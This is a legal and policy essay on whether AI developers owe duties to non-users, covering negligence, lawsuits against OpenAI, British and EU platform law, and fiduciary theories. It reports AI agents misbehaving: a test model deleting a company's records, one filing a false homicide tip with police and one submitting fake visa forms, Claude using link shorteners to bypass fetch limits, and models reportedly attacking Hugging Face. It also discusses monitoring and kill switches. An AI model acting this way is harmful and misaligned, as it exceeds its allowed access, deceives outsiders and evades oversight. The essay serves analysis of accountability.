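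Unexpected behaviour creates a further difficulty, even when someone is physically hurt, because the more narrowly a judge defines the harm, the less foreseeable it becomes. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of an agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, so that the patient dies. The family's lawyers will describe the risk generally, as a scheduling agent putting patients in the wrong order. The developer's lawyers will describe the exact chain of events, which nobody could have predicted.

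Weil would have judges choose the general description, as the IMDA paper did for its trading agent. He proposes this for the causation stage, where courts decide whether a harm is too remote. In Abungu's summary of his argument, some AI failures are fairly predictable, but complex alignment failures and malicious misuse make foreseeability very uncertain. Weil also favours strict liability, which would remove much of the problem.

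### Repairs from inside negligence law

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers improving negligence law to replacing it. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, can serve as speakers, tools or agents in almost any field, so he thinks a flexible standard of reasonable care suits them better than rules written for particular products or dangers. He also argues that negligence takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

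He proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, where the failure of a new car's brakes can itself be evidence of a defect. Under this doctrine, if a model does something much like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety that people are entitled to expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

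The wider duty almost exactly fills the gap in case A. Someone whose data a model copied could recover for economic loss or distress because a human who did the same would have committed a serious wrong, and nobody would have to decide what the model intended. The malfunction doctrine would help the victim with evidence, since only the developer has the training records and logs. Juries may already reason this way. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the jury consultant Jorge Monroy expects jurors to treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

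If courts adopted both changes, premise 4 would lose much of its support, because the control principle would no longer be the only way for those people to get a remedy. Ramakrishnan's test depends on what the model did, so a victim would not have to show that the developer had any power over her. But his changes would not cover case B, where the police suffered neither economic nor emotional injury, and they would not help people who never find out that a model harmed them.

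Ramakrishnan acknowledges a related weakness in that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks that only they can discover. A rule that made disclosures like Anthropic's expensive but did nothing to companies that never looked for risks would leave non-users worse off. He concludes that lawsuits after harm occurs cannot replace regulation in advance.

Abungu deals with foreseeability, and only for personal injury by highly autonomous agents. He would leave the law alone where it already favours injured people. In states where judges decide duty by examining whether the particular accident was foreseeable, he would have them accept broad categories of foreseeable harm instead, such as injuries by agents through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts in detail when deciding breach and causation, so a developer that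 took proper care could still win.

His justification is that developers choose to build systems that are hard to predict, giving up transparency and direct control for accuracy and efficiency, so it would be unfair to let them plead surprise. This is convincing about choices such as how much an agent may do without approval. It is weaker about the models themselves, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose workings people fully understand, and the only alternative may be not to build it. That supports making developers pay for accidents whatever care they took more than it supports treating the accidents as foreseen. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same doubt about negligence in general, arguing that a test of reasonable care may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

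### The suits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits now raise the question of how far these duties extend to people harmed by ChatGPT users. As of early December 2026, the reported rulings in these cases dealt with procedure, evidence and one user's account. None decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to someone outside the conversation.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco in December 2025. The estate alleges that OpenAI "designed and distributed a defective product" that validated Soelberg's delusions about his mother (Fortune, 2025). Its claims include negligent design, failure to warn, strict product liability and wrongful death. The complaint therefore follows *Maynard* in focusing mainly on what OpenAI built. The estate's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Courthouse News that AI had drawn mentally unstable people into conspiracies that could harm "innocent third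 parties".

Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it or put it on hold because the two cases overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He thought a model might encourage self-harm without encouraging harm to others, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. By that reasoning, the mother's estate has a claim that does not depend on her son's, but it will have to show that OpenAI should have known its chatbot endangered the people around vulnerable users, and evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger to the users themselves will not be enough.

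A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the same question about knowledge. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the suspect on which gun to use and when the most people would be in one place. The widow of one of the two people killed sued OpenAI in May 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet (Fortune, 2026). In court, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the suspect was planning and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

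OpenAI will find it harder to plead ignorance in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), because the plaintiff had told it what was happening. She alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. In August 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed it. It rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologised to him. In November she wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. Someone replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. He went on to threaten her life, and police arrested him in January 2026.

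Her lawyers come closer than anyone else to pleading a control principle. They argue that OpenAI owed her a duty because of its "control over access to and use of ChatGPT", including its power to suspend and restore accounts, and what it knew about this user. The claim is negligent entrustment, which traditionally covers people who lend a car to a driver they know is drunk. It requires no special relationship, because the fault lies in handing over the car. Her claim is strongest for the day OpenAI restored the user's account. Her difficulty is that she claims mainly for emotional distress and damage to her reputation, harms that negligence law protects people from least.

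In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn granted her relief that damages could not provide, ordering OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said that it had suspended the account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her description of the November correspondence. The order shows that a developer can easily act when a court tells it to, but it was temporary and decided nothing about duty.

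The Tumbler Ridge suits concern a warning that OpenAI did not give. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the British Columbia town and then herself. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families and the province. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police about messages that staff had flagged as dangerous. Another complaint refers to two such recommendations. OpenAI replies that its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

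On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), its central argument is that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

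OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar was unlike the therapist's relationship with his patient in *Tarasoff*. A therapist treats one patient at a time, is trained to assess danger and has agreed to look after the patient, and none of this was true of OpenAI. But the therapist's duty also rested on knowledge, and if the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff had read the messages and recognised the danger. ChatGPT's 1,800 refusals could count both for and against the company. They suggest that ChatGPT did not encourage her as it allegedly encouraged Soelberg, which weakens any claim modelled on *Maynard* or *Weirum*, but they were also signs that something was wrong.

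Much will depend on what she wrote. If she named a school or particular people, the plaintiffs can argue that the victims were identifiable. If she wrote only about violence in general, *Thompson* weighs against them. Days before OpenAI filed its motion, a federal judge refused to keep her conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

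## Platform duties of care compared with the control principle

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to the particular people Van Rootselaar shot. A regulator enforcing an industry-wide duty of care has an easier task, because it can act before anyone is harmed and does not have to trace one victim's injury to one company's failure. Britain and the European Union have passed laws of roughly this kind for social media companies, American senators have drafted several similar bills, and lawmakers now want to extend these duties to chatbots. If these laws protect non-users as well as customers, the control principle adds little to them, and premise 4 fails.

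### A duty modelled on buildings and factories

The British law grew out of a proposal by Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom, the communications regulator. In *Online harm reduction*, a report for the Carnegie UK Trust, Woods and Perrin (2019) compared a social network to a building that its owner opens to the public. The company writes the rules, designs the software and decides how much to spend on enforcement, and these choices encourage some behaviour and discourage others. British law already requires the occupier of a building to take reasonable care that visitors are safe there. Woods and Perrin thought it should require something similar of a company that creates a public space online.

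Woods and Perrin took most of the wording of their proposed duty of care from workplace law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", so an employer can refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Woods and Perrin did not want to rely on negligence because it limits claims for distress and for harm done by a third person, and a statute can settle these points in advance. Under their proposal, the regulator would agree with each company on how to measure a harm such as bullying, the company would spend money on reducing it, and the two would then measure it again. A company that made no progress could face a large fine.

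The January 2019 version of Woods and Perrin's *Internet Harm Reduction* described a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but only to users. By April, they had noticed that this left out people who do not use a service. Someone may post intimate pictures of a woman on a service she has never joined, and they argued that the company's obligation to her should not depend on whether she has an account. The comparison between a platform and a building does not cover her case, because she has never been a visitor.

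Woods and Perrin found a better model in section 3 of the 1974 Act, which requires employers to avoid exposing people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. They proposed a second, weaker duty that would require a company to run its service so that non-users were not "appreciably harmed" by it, again so far as is reasonably practicable.

In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London under section 3 for failing to properly maintain its cooling towers, which could have spread the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease. The court did not require proof that a passer-by had inhaled any bacteria, because exposing the public to the risk was enough. The museum controlled the towers but had no control over the passers-by and no relationship with them.

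A duty like this would protect non-users, but under the proposal individuals could not complain to the regulator or sue for breach. Designated organisations could instead bring a "super-complaint" about a general problem.

### What Parliament kept

In the same month, the government published its own plans in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy. According to Kemp Little's *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), the central idea was a statutory duty of care to service users, which left out the second duty. Critics thought even this was too broad. *Online harm a risky duty of care*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, objected that the White Paper listed 23 kinds of harm, and warned that a loosely drafted duty could undermine the rule of law it was supposed to bring to the internet.

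The *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes specific duties, mainly about illegal content and the protection of children, rather than a general duty of care. Companies must assess and reduce the risk of harm to "individuals", not only users, from illegal content and from people using the service to commit certain offences that the Act calls priority offences. Its definition of harm also covers harm that occurs when content leads one person to do something to another. As written, that comes very close to Suzanne Adams's situation.

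The right to report content is narrower. Companies must let "affected persons" report illegal content and complain if they think the company is neglecting its duties about such content. An affected person is a non-user in the United Kingdom who fits one of four descriptions:

- The content is about that person.
- The person belongs to a group with a particular characteristic, and the content targets the group.
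- The person is a parent of, or an adult responsible for, a child who uses the service or is the subject of the content.
- The person is an adult who helps another adult to use the service, and that other adult needs the help and is a user or the subject of the content.

The woman in the intimate pictures fits the first description if she lives in Britain but not if she lives in Dublin, although the pictures and the harm may be the same.

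These provisions would do little in the three cases. Suppose Adams had lived in London and the Act had covered ChatGPT. Her son's conversations were partly about her, so she could have reported them, but only if she had seen them and believed they were illegal. Telling a man that his mother is trying to poison him is not usually a crime. The duty to reduce harm to individuals also covers only illegal content and priority offences. The Act would not help the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted either, since it defines harm as physical or psychological harm. In case B, the false tip was on a police website, not on a service that Anthropic provided.

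Under the Act, a non-user who is dissatisfied with how a company handles their individual complaint cannot take it elsewhere. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that Ofcom cannot resolve such complaints, though it can use them to judge whether companies are doing enough. The Act does allow eligible organisations to bring super-complaints about significant harm to members of the public as well as to users.

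Protection for non-users also depends on how Ofcom uses its powers. *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence given to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026, records the view of Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the White Paper, that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Woods told the same hearing that Ofcom's codes of practice concentrate on matters the Act mentions explicitly, such as removing illegal content and checking users' ages. If she is right, Ofcom is unlikely to rely on the word "individuals" to give non-users much protection, and they would need an express duty like the one she and Perrin drafted.

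### Chatbots under the British Act

As of December 2026, whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers some services because they search the internet or let users share content. The Act does not cover a chatbot that only generates its own replies. Ofcom could therefore investigate the social network X over sexualised images that people had made with the Grok chatbot, but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. This gap matters to non-users because someone can make a sexualised image of a person who has never used either service.

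The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers a power to close the gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), the same Act created offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these apply to both individuals and companies. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) notes that ministers are asking how to close the gaps, not whether to. Companies that broke the new rules could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

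The consultation covers "tools that act on a user's behalf", which would include many AI agents. Ministers have mostly described the aim as protecting users. When the government announced that it intended to take the power, it said that chatbots should "protect their users from illegal content", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But the power is wider. According to the law firm Wiggin, it concerns harm from illegal AI-generated content and from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences". Regulations could therefore require a developer to reduce the risk that fraudsters will use its agent to cheat strangers.

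Unlike a social network, an AI agent can cheat a stranger when nobody asked it to. It is hard to see how platform duties of care could cover this, because they are built around illegal content and human offences, and offences such as fraud generally require a dishonest person. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the campaigner Baroness Kidron complained that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so when one entraps a child there is no perpetrator to pursue. She added that the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints. Her concern was children who talk to chatbots, but someone harmed by an agent's unprompted act would face both problems.

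### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 relies less on criminal offences. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, operation or use of their services, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors check the companies' work, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

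A large platform cannot ignore one of these risks just because the people affected have no accounts. Anyone, user or not, can notify a platform of illegal content and challenge its decision on the notice. But only "recipients of the service", meaning people who use it, have an express right to compensation.

The word "systemic" creates a further problem for individuals. If an agent destroys one small company's records, the loss may ruin the company without being a risk to society, so a regulator would have to treat it as a sign of what the same model might do elsewhere. That approach makes sense for case A, since Anthropic had four such incidents, but the harm to any one victim then matters mainly as evidence. The Digital Services Act also fits chatbots awkwardly, because its heaviest duties concern search engines and platforms that spread users' content. A chatbot with a search function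 might count as a search engine, but one that books hotels or writes code probably would not.

### American proposals for children

The best-known proposal in the United States is the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in 2022. The Senate passed a version of it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. That version would have required platforms to take reasonable care, when designing features that keep minors online, to prevent harms such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and bullying. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would have enforced the duty. Civil liberties groups had argued that platforms would respond by removing lawful material about subjects like sexuality, a common objection to duties of care that concern speech.

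Blackburn included much of the idea in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes its duty on platforms to prevent foreseeable harm to minors and its separate duty of care for chatbots. The FTC would treat breaches of the chatbot duty as unfair or deceptive business practices. The draft would also ban minors from using AI companions and require every chatbot user to prove their age.

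Its liability provisions offer non-users more than its duties of care do. Developers could have to pay not only for physical injury but also for financial harm, damage to reputation and psychological anguish, which negligence law often excludes. If courts let bystanders claim, as many already do in product liability, the woman in the intimate pictures or the volunteer attacked in an agent's article could plausibly sue.

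On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* called on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. Companies would have to guard against foreseeable harm to minors when designing, developing and operating chatbots, test their products for child safety and publish the results. The policy group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and that companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also wants victims to have a clear way to sue, unlike Woods and Perrin, who would have left enforcement to the regulator.

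The article begins with Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy in October. Families had claimed that its products contributed to teenagers' suicides and encouraged some teenagers to be violent towards relatives. Yet the proposed duty covers only harm to minors. If a chatbot encouraged a 15-year-old to attack his mother, the company would have breached its duty to the boy, but his mother would have to rely on the general law, leaving her in much the same position as Adams.

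### Companies that hold people's trust

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, compared technology companies to doctors and lawyers. Clients have to tell a lawyer damaging things to get useful advice, and the law forbids the lawyer to use those things against them. People similarly reveal a great deal to companies like Facebook and Google, cannot see what happens to the information, and have to trust the companies not to exploit them with it. Balkin called such companies information fiduciaries. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's, so they could still sell advertising, but they could not manipulate the people who had trusted them. He also hoped the comparison would avoid a conflict with American free speech law, which already lets the government restrict how professionals use their clients' confidences.

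Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe a duty of loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when users spend more time online and see more advertisements. Khan and Pozen thought a duty of loyalty to users could not fix this conflict, because the companies' business depended on exploiting users' attention. They also feared that calling the largest companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up monopolies. Balkin answers that directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a statute could put users first. That deals with the legal conflict, but the company would still have a strong financial reason to interpret its duty narrowly.

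In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) applies the idea to AI assistants and tries to avoid these objections by limiting it to long-term users. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users cannot check those decisions, and come to depend on them as they disclose more about themselves. Lange argues that the developer therefore owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

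Control is necessary to Lange's argument but not sufficient. An employer also has discretion over interests that matter greatly to an employee, but the law does not normally treat employers as fiduciaries. On Lange's account, the developer becomes one because it has undertaken to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on this. No signed agreement is needed, because offering an assistant that expresses concern for the user and invites confidences amounts to an undertaking. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant offers companionship or sensitive advice, encourages people to disclose a lot, and is suited to months of use. By these standards, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would also qualify.

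### Why trust leaves strangers out

Non-users have no assistant to confide in and have received no promise, even an implied one. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had not trusted Anthropic with them. The police in Philadelphia did not know that Anthropic was involved, so they could not have relied on any undertaking from it.

Pedestrians trust drivers to stop at red lights, and website owners trust software companies not to release programs that attack them. A defender of fiduciary duties might answer that everyone relies on strangers in this way to some extent, but such trust is only an expectation that others will be careful, which negligence law already protects. Loyalty means giving someone's interests priority, and a company cannot give everyone's interests priority at once. The fiduciary theory of states does not depend on reliance, so it can include people who never chose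 their rulers, but in doing so it reduces loyalty to something like fair treatment.

Fiduciary duties to users could still protect other people indirectly. Lange gives the example of a vulnerable user whose grip on reality weakens over weeks while an assistant confirms his distorted beliefs. The user cannot see the change from one conversation to the next, but the developer can find such patterns in its data. Lange thinks a developer that could look for these patterns breaches its duty of care by not looking, whether or not it could have prevented any harm. If OpenAI had owed Soelberg this duty and kept it, his mother might have been safer. She would have benefited without having any claim, like the neighbours of a patient whose doctor treats an infectious disease.

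Lange's duty of loyalty does not protect non-users from a dangerous user, because it forbids a developer to subordinate the user's interests to those of third parties. Someone who tells a chatbot that he intends to kill his neighbour has a strong interest in nobody calling the police. Doctors and lawyers face the same conflict, and the law has had to make exceptions for it, as California's Supreme Court did for therapists in *Tarasoff*. Such an exception rests on the danger to the neighbour, so it cannot come from the user's trust. Developers therefore need a separate duty to non-users, or at least a clear limit on their loyalty to users.

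In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin argued that companies using algorithms are fiduciaries for their customers but have a different duty to the general public, which is not to make it bear the harm their activities cause. He compared this harm to pollution. On this view, a person who loses a job because of a bad automated score is like someone living downwind of a factory, whom the owner must not poison even though they have never dealt with each other. This argument is much closer to the Inter-American Court's reasoning about the source of cross-border damage than to a duty based on trust.

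### The duties side by side

The table compares these duties with the control tests that the European Court of Human Rights applies to states abroad.

| Point of comparison | European Court's control tests | Online Safety Act 2023 | Digital Services Act, rules on systemic risk | American proposals on minors | Fiduciary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Control over an area or a person | Providing a social media or search service with links to the UK | Running a very large platform or search engine in the EU | Offering a platform or chatbot that minors use | Power over users' interests or information, together with their trust |
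| Whom it protects | Anyone under that control, whatever their nationality | Mainly users, with some protection for other people in the UK | Society in the EU, including non-users | Minors, mainly as users | Users |
| Individuals or overall risk | Individuals | Overall risk | Overall risk | Overall risk, though some proposals add claims in court | Individuals |
| What it requires | Every Convention right in a controlled area, or the rights relevant to a controlled person | Risk assessment, removal of illegal content, child safety measures and complaint procedures | Risk assessment, reasonable steps to reduce risks, and audits | Reasonable care in design | Loyalty and care, with good faith and candour for Lange |
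| Who enforces it | Victims, in national courts and then the European Court | Ofcom | European Commission | Mainly the FTC | Depends on the proposal; Lange wants independent reviews |
| Main limits | Shelling during active fighting, and influence without control | Physical or psychological harm, proportionality and UK territory | Size of the service and scale of the risk | Age and foreseeability | The end of the relationship of trust |

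Control also matters to the British duty. Under the Act, the provider of a social network is whoever controls who can use it, and the provider of a machine-generated service is whoever controls the machine. Woods told the Lords that the design of a service influences what people see and do, and that it seemed legitimate to make companies responsible for that design because it was "something that the companies control". In these laws, as in the judgment on BHP's dam, a company has duties because it controls a source of danger, and nobody has to prove that it had power over the person harmed.

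Platform duties are less of a rival to the control principle than they first appear. If premise 1 includes control over the source of harm, then Britain and the EU have already written a version of the principle into law, but have given most of the protection to customers and to people within their own borders. The principle gives a reason to object to that choice, because a company has the same control over a harmful design whether or not the victim has an account. If premise 1 requires power over the victim, as the European Court usually does, platform law gives the principle little support and is a better place than the principle to look for protection.

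Platform law began with people who had chosen a service, while the strongest cases in human rights law concern prisoners, who had no choice. Non-users of AI are more like prisoners in this one respect, because they can't protect themselves by reading the terms of service, switching to a safer product or closing an account.

A duty to lower overall risk can leave some victims with no grounds for complaint. Suppose fraudsters use a developer's agent to cheat 10,000 strangers a year, and the developer cuts that number to 1,000. A regulator might reasonably praise the developer and do nothing for the remaining thousand. The European Court of Human Rights would not accept a similar defence from a state that had tortured fewer prisoners than the year before, because each prisoner has a right not to be tortured. Still, the developer's improvement spared 9,000 people, which individual lawsuits might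 never have achieved. Overall-risk duties suit accidents and misuse, where some harm will occur whatever anyone does, but they are poorly suited to deliberate wrongs.

Human rights law is closer to the platform model when the danger comes from a third person. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy's father dead. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, but that they do not have to prevent every murder. Even a state with full control over its territory therefore does not owe people like Adams a guarantee of safety, and it would be strange to demand more from OpenAI.

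Non-users would notice the difference most in enforcement. Victims who know what happened can press a claim against a government that would prefer to ignore them, as Litvinenko's widow did. There is no such pressure in a system that relies on a regulator if the regulator is cautious, and the evidence to the Lords suggests that Ofcom has been. But a regulator can demand documents from a company before any victim comes forward, which would help people who don't know that anything has happened to them, like some of those in case A.

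Platform law could also reward a company for giving up control, as the control principle might. If a developer published its model's weights, the provider under the British definition would probably be whoever operated each copy, not the developer.

### What each could borrow

Woods and Perrin's second duty would be the most useful addition to the control principle. The European Court rejected control over interests in *Duarte Agostinho* mainly because it saw no limit to the number of people who could claim. Section 3 of the workplace Act has protected everyone whom a British employer's business may affect for half a century, and employers have coped. It requires only reasonably practicable precautions, and a regulator prevents an excessive number of claims. A developer's duty to non-users could work the same way. It would protect people nobody could identify in advance, which answers the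 objection that a developer does not choose its victims.

Platform law could borrow from the human rights cases the idea that a victim is entitled to an explanation. In the Storimans case, Russia owed an investigation even though the missile strike was outside its jurisdiction. A developer could similarly be required to investigate serious harm to an identifiable stranger and report the result to that person, even if it turned out to have done nothing wrong. This would cost much less than giving everyone a right to damages and, unlike a fine paid to the government, would give the woman in the pictures an explanation.

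Legislators could also stop making protection depend on where the victim is. The British Act counts someone as an affected person only if they are in the United Kingdom, even if the company and its servers are in Britain. The *Wieder and Guarnieri* judgment on surveillance avoided this result by treating interception in Britain as an interference with privacy there, wherever the owners of the messages lived. Parliament could let people abroad report illegal content about them on British services without claiming authority to regulate the rest of the internet.

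Regulators could adopt the rule in *Al-Skeini* that duties extend only as far as the power that gives rise to them. Under that rule, a developer whose agent held a non-user's medical records would have to keep them secure and answer that person's questions about them.

Two of Lange's fiduciary duties would also work without trust. The duty of candour requires a developer to disclose facts that the other person needs to protect their interests, and the police in Philadelphia needed to know that a machine had written the tip. The duty to look for harm does not depend on trust either, because the developer is often the only party that can find it. But Lange acknowledges that building the capacity to detect such harm gives a developer more power over its users. If developers also had to search for threats to strangers, they would have to read more of what their customers write, and the law would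 need to limit both the search and how developers use the results.

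## What a duty to non-users would require

A developer's duties could be "divided and tailored" to its control, as a state's are under *Al-Skeini*. The developer has almost sole control over training, shares control while agents are running, and often holds the only evidence afterwards. At each stage, it would have a duty to do what its control makes possible. This assumes that control over the source of harm is enough to create a duty. If premise 1 requires power over the victim, a developer would owe little until after the harm, when it holds evidence about people it can name.

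### Before and during an agent's work

Nobody knows before release whom a model will harm, so the developer owes the same precautions to everyone, as the Science Museum did to people walking past its cooling towers. The developer should test how the model treats non-users as well as how well it serves users, since an agent that floods strangers with messages may be doing what its user asked. A developer that plans to publish the weights should take more care before release.

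Testing can itself endanger non-users. Under the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, courts would consider whether a developer had tested human control of its model in realistic conditions as well as in a laboratory. For an agent, the most realistic test setting is the open internet, where it can affect people who don't use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, after finding the tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the conditions agents meet after release. Developers could restore some realism by building copies of websites or asking site owners for permission to test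 on their sites.

The developer also sets limits on what an agent may do to outsiders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to submit anything destructive, but submitting a form that asks the public for help does not look destructive. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that another Anthropic test model sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. A better rule would depend on what an action does to the recipient. An agent should not put false statements into someone else's records, commit a stranger to anything, or bypass a barrier an owner has set up. Ordinary transactions could continue; for example, a restaurant wants people to fill in its booking form. In doubtful cases the agent could ask its user, but the user does not bear the harm and may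 be willing to take risks with somebody else's system.

Models sometimes find ways around limits. In its October disclosure, Anthropic described Claude using link-shortening services to get past restrictions on the pages it could fetch. Some limits therefore have to be enforced outside the model, for instance by a network that blocks all outgoing form submissions during a test.

A developer that hosts its model can also watch its agents and stop them. In July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's bill is stricter because it would not let a developer clear itself by pointing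 to a switch that nobody could realistically have used in time. Being able to stop the runs did not help in case A because nobody knew there was anything to stop, so a duty to stop harmful agents is worth little unless developers also have a duty to look for them.

Conversations between a user and a chatbot need a lighter rule, because looking for danger there means reading what people write in private. The *Osman* standard for the police, which concerns only real and immediate risks to identified people, would be a reasonable model. It would cover the woman in *Jane Doe*, who gave OpenAI her stalker's name. It would have helped Suzanne Adams only if OpenAI had good reason to think her son was about to attack her.

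### After the harm

The duty to notify victims follows most directly from what the developer controls, since victims often have no other way to learn what happened. The developer should tell them what the agent did and when, which data it accessed or changed, and that a machine did it. If the developer knows only that a company's database leaked, it can tell the company, which knows whose data was inside. Victims may not want publicity, however. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October disclosure, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

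An investigation should establish who else suffered the same harm. In case A, Anthropic first used an AI agent to search the logs, and the agent missed a set of tests that had also had internet access. The company found them in August while assembling records for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search then found 9.2 million logs with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic found the missed tests while preparing for an outside inspection, which is a good argument for requiring outside investigators in serious cases. Relying on a developer's own model to search for that model's misconduct is also uncomfortable, though no human team could read 9.2 million logs.

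Investigators need records. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, says the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including model weights. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years, and would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them.

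Repair means undoing the damage as far as possible by restoring deleted records, removing malicious code or correcting false information. It is narrower than compensation. Even a developer that was not careless can often repair the damage cheaply if it has backups of what its agent changed.

Non-users also need a way to complain that does not require an account. A complaint should reach a person who can act on it, and the complainant should get an answer and be able to take the matter to someone outside the company. Some people could abuse the procedure, such as a stalker who reports his victim to get her account closed, so the developer should look at the evidence before it acts and let the user appeal.

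### The false tip, step by step

In case B, Anthropic's duties would have begun before the model reached the police website. Because Anthropic had sent Haiku 4.5 to random pages, it could expect the model to come across forms that real institutions read. Blocking form submissions would have been a simple precaution. A limit on false statements to outsiders would have prohibited the tip, no matter how harmless the form looked.

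The model sent the tip at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, which ended with a request that the police get in touch if the information was relevant. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later. Form submissions are easy to record, so regular checks of them should have found it much sooner.

Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police. For comparison, European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. Anthropic had found other incidents at about the same time and may have wanted to understand them all, but it could have sent the police a short warning first and the details later.

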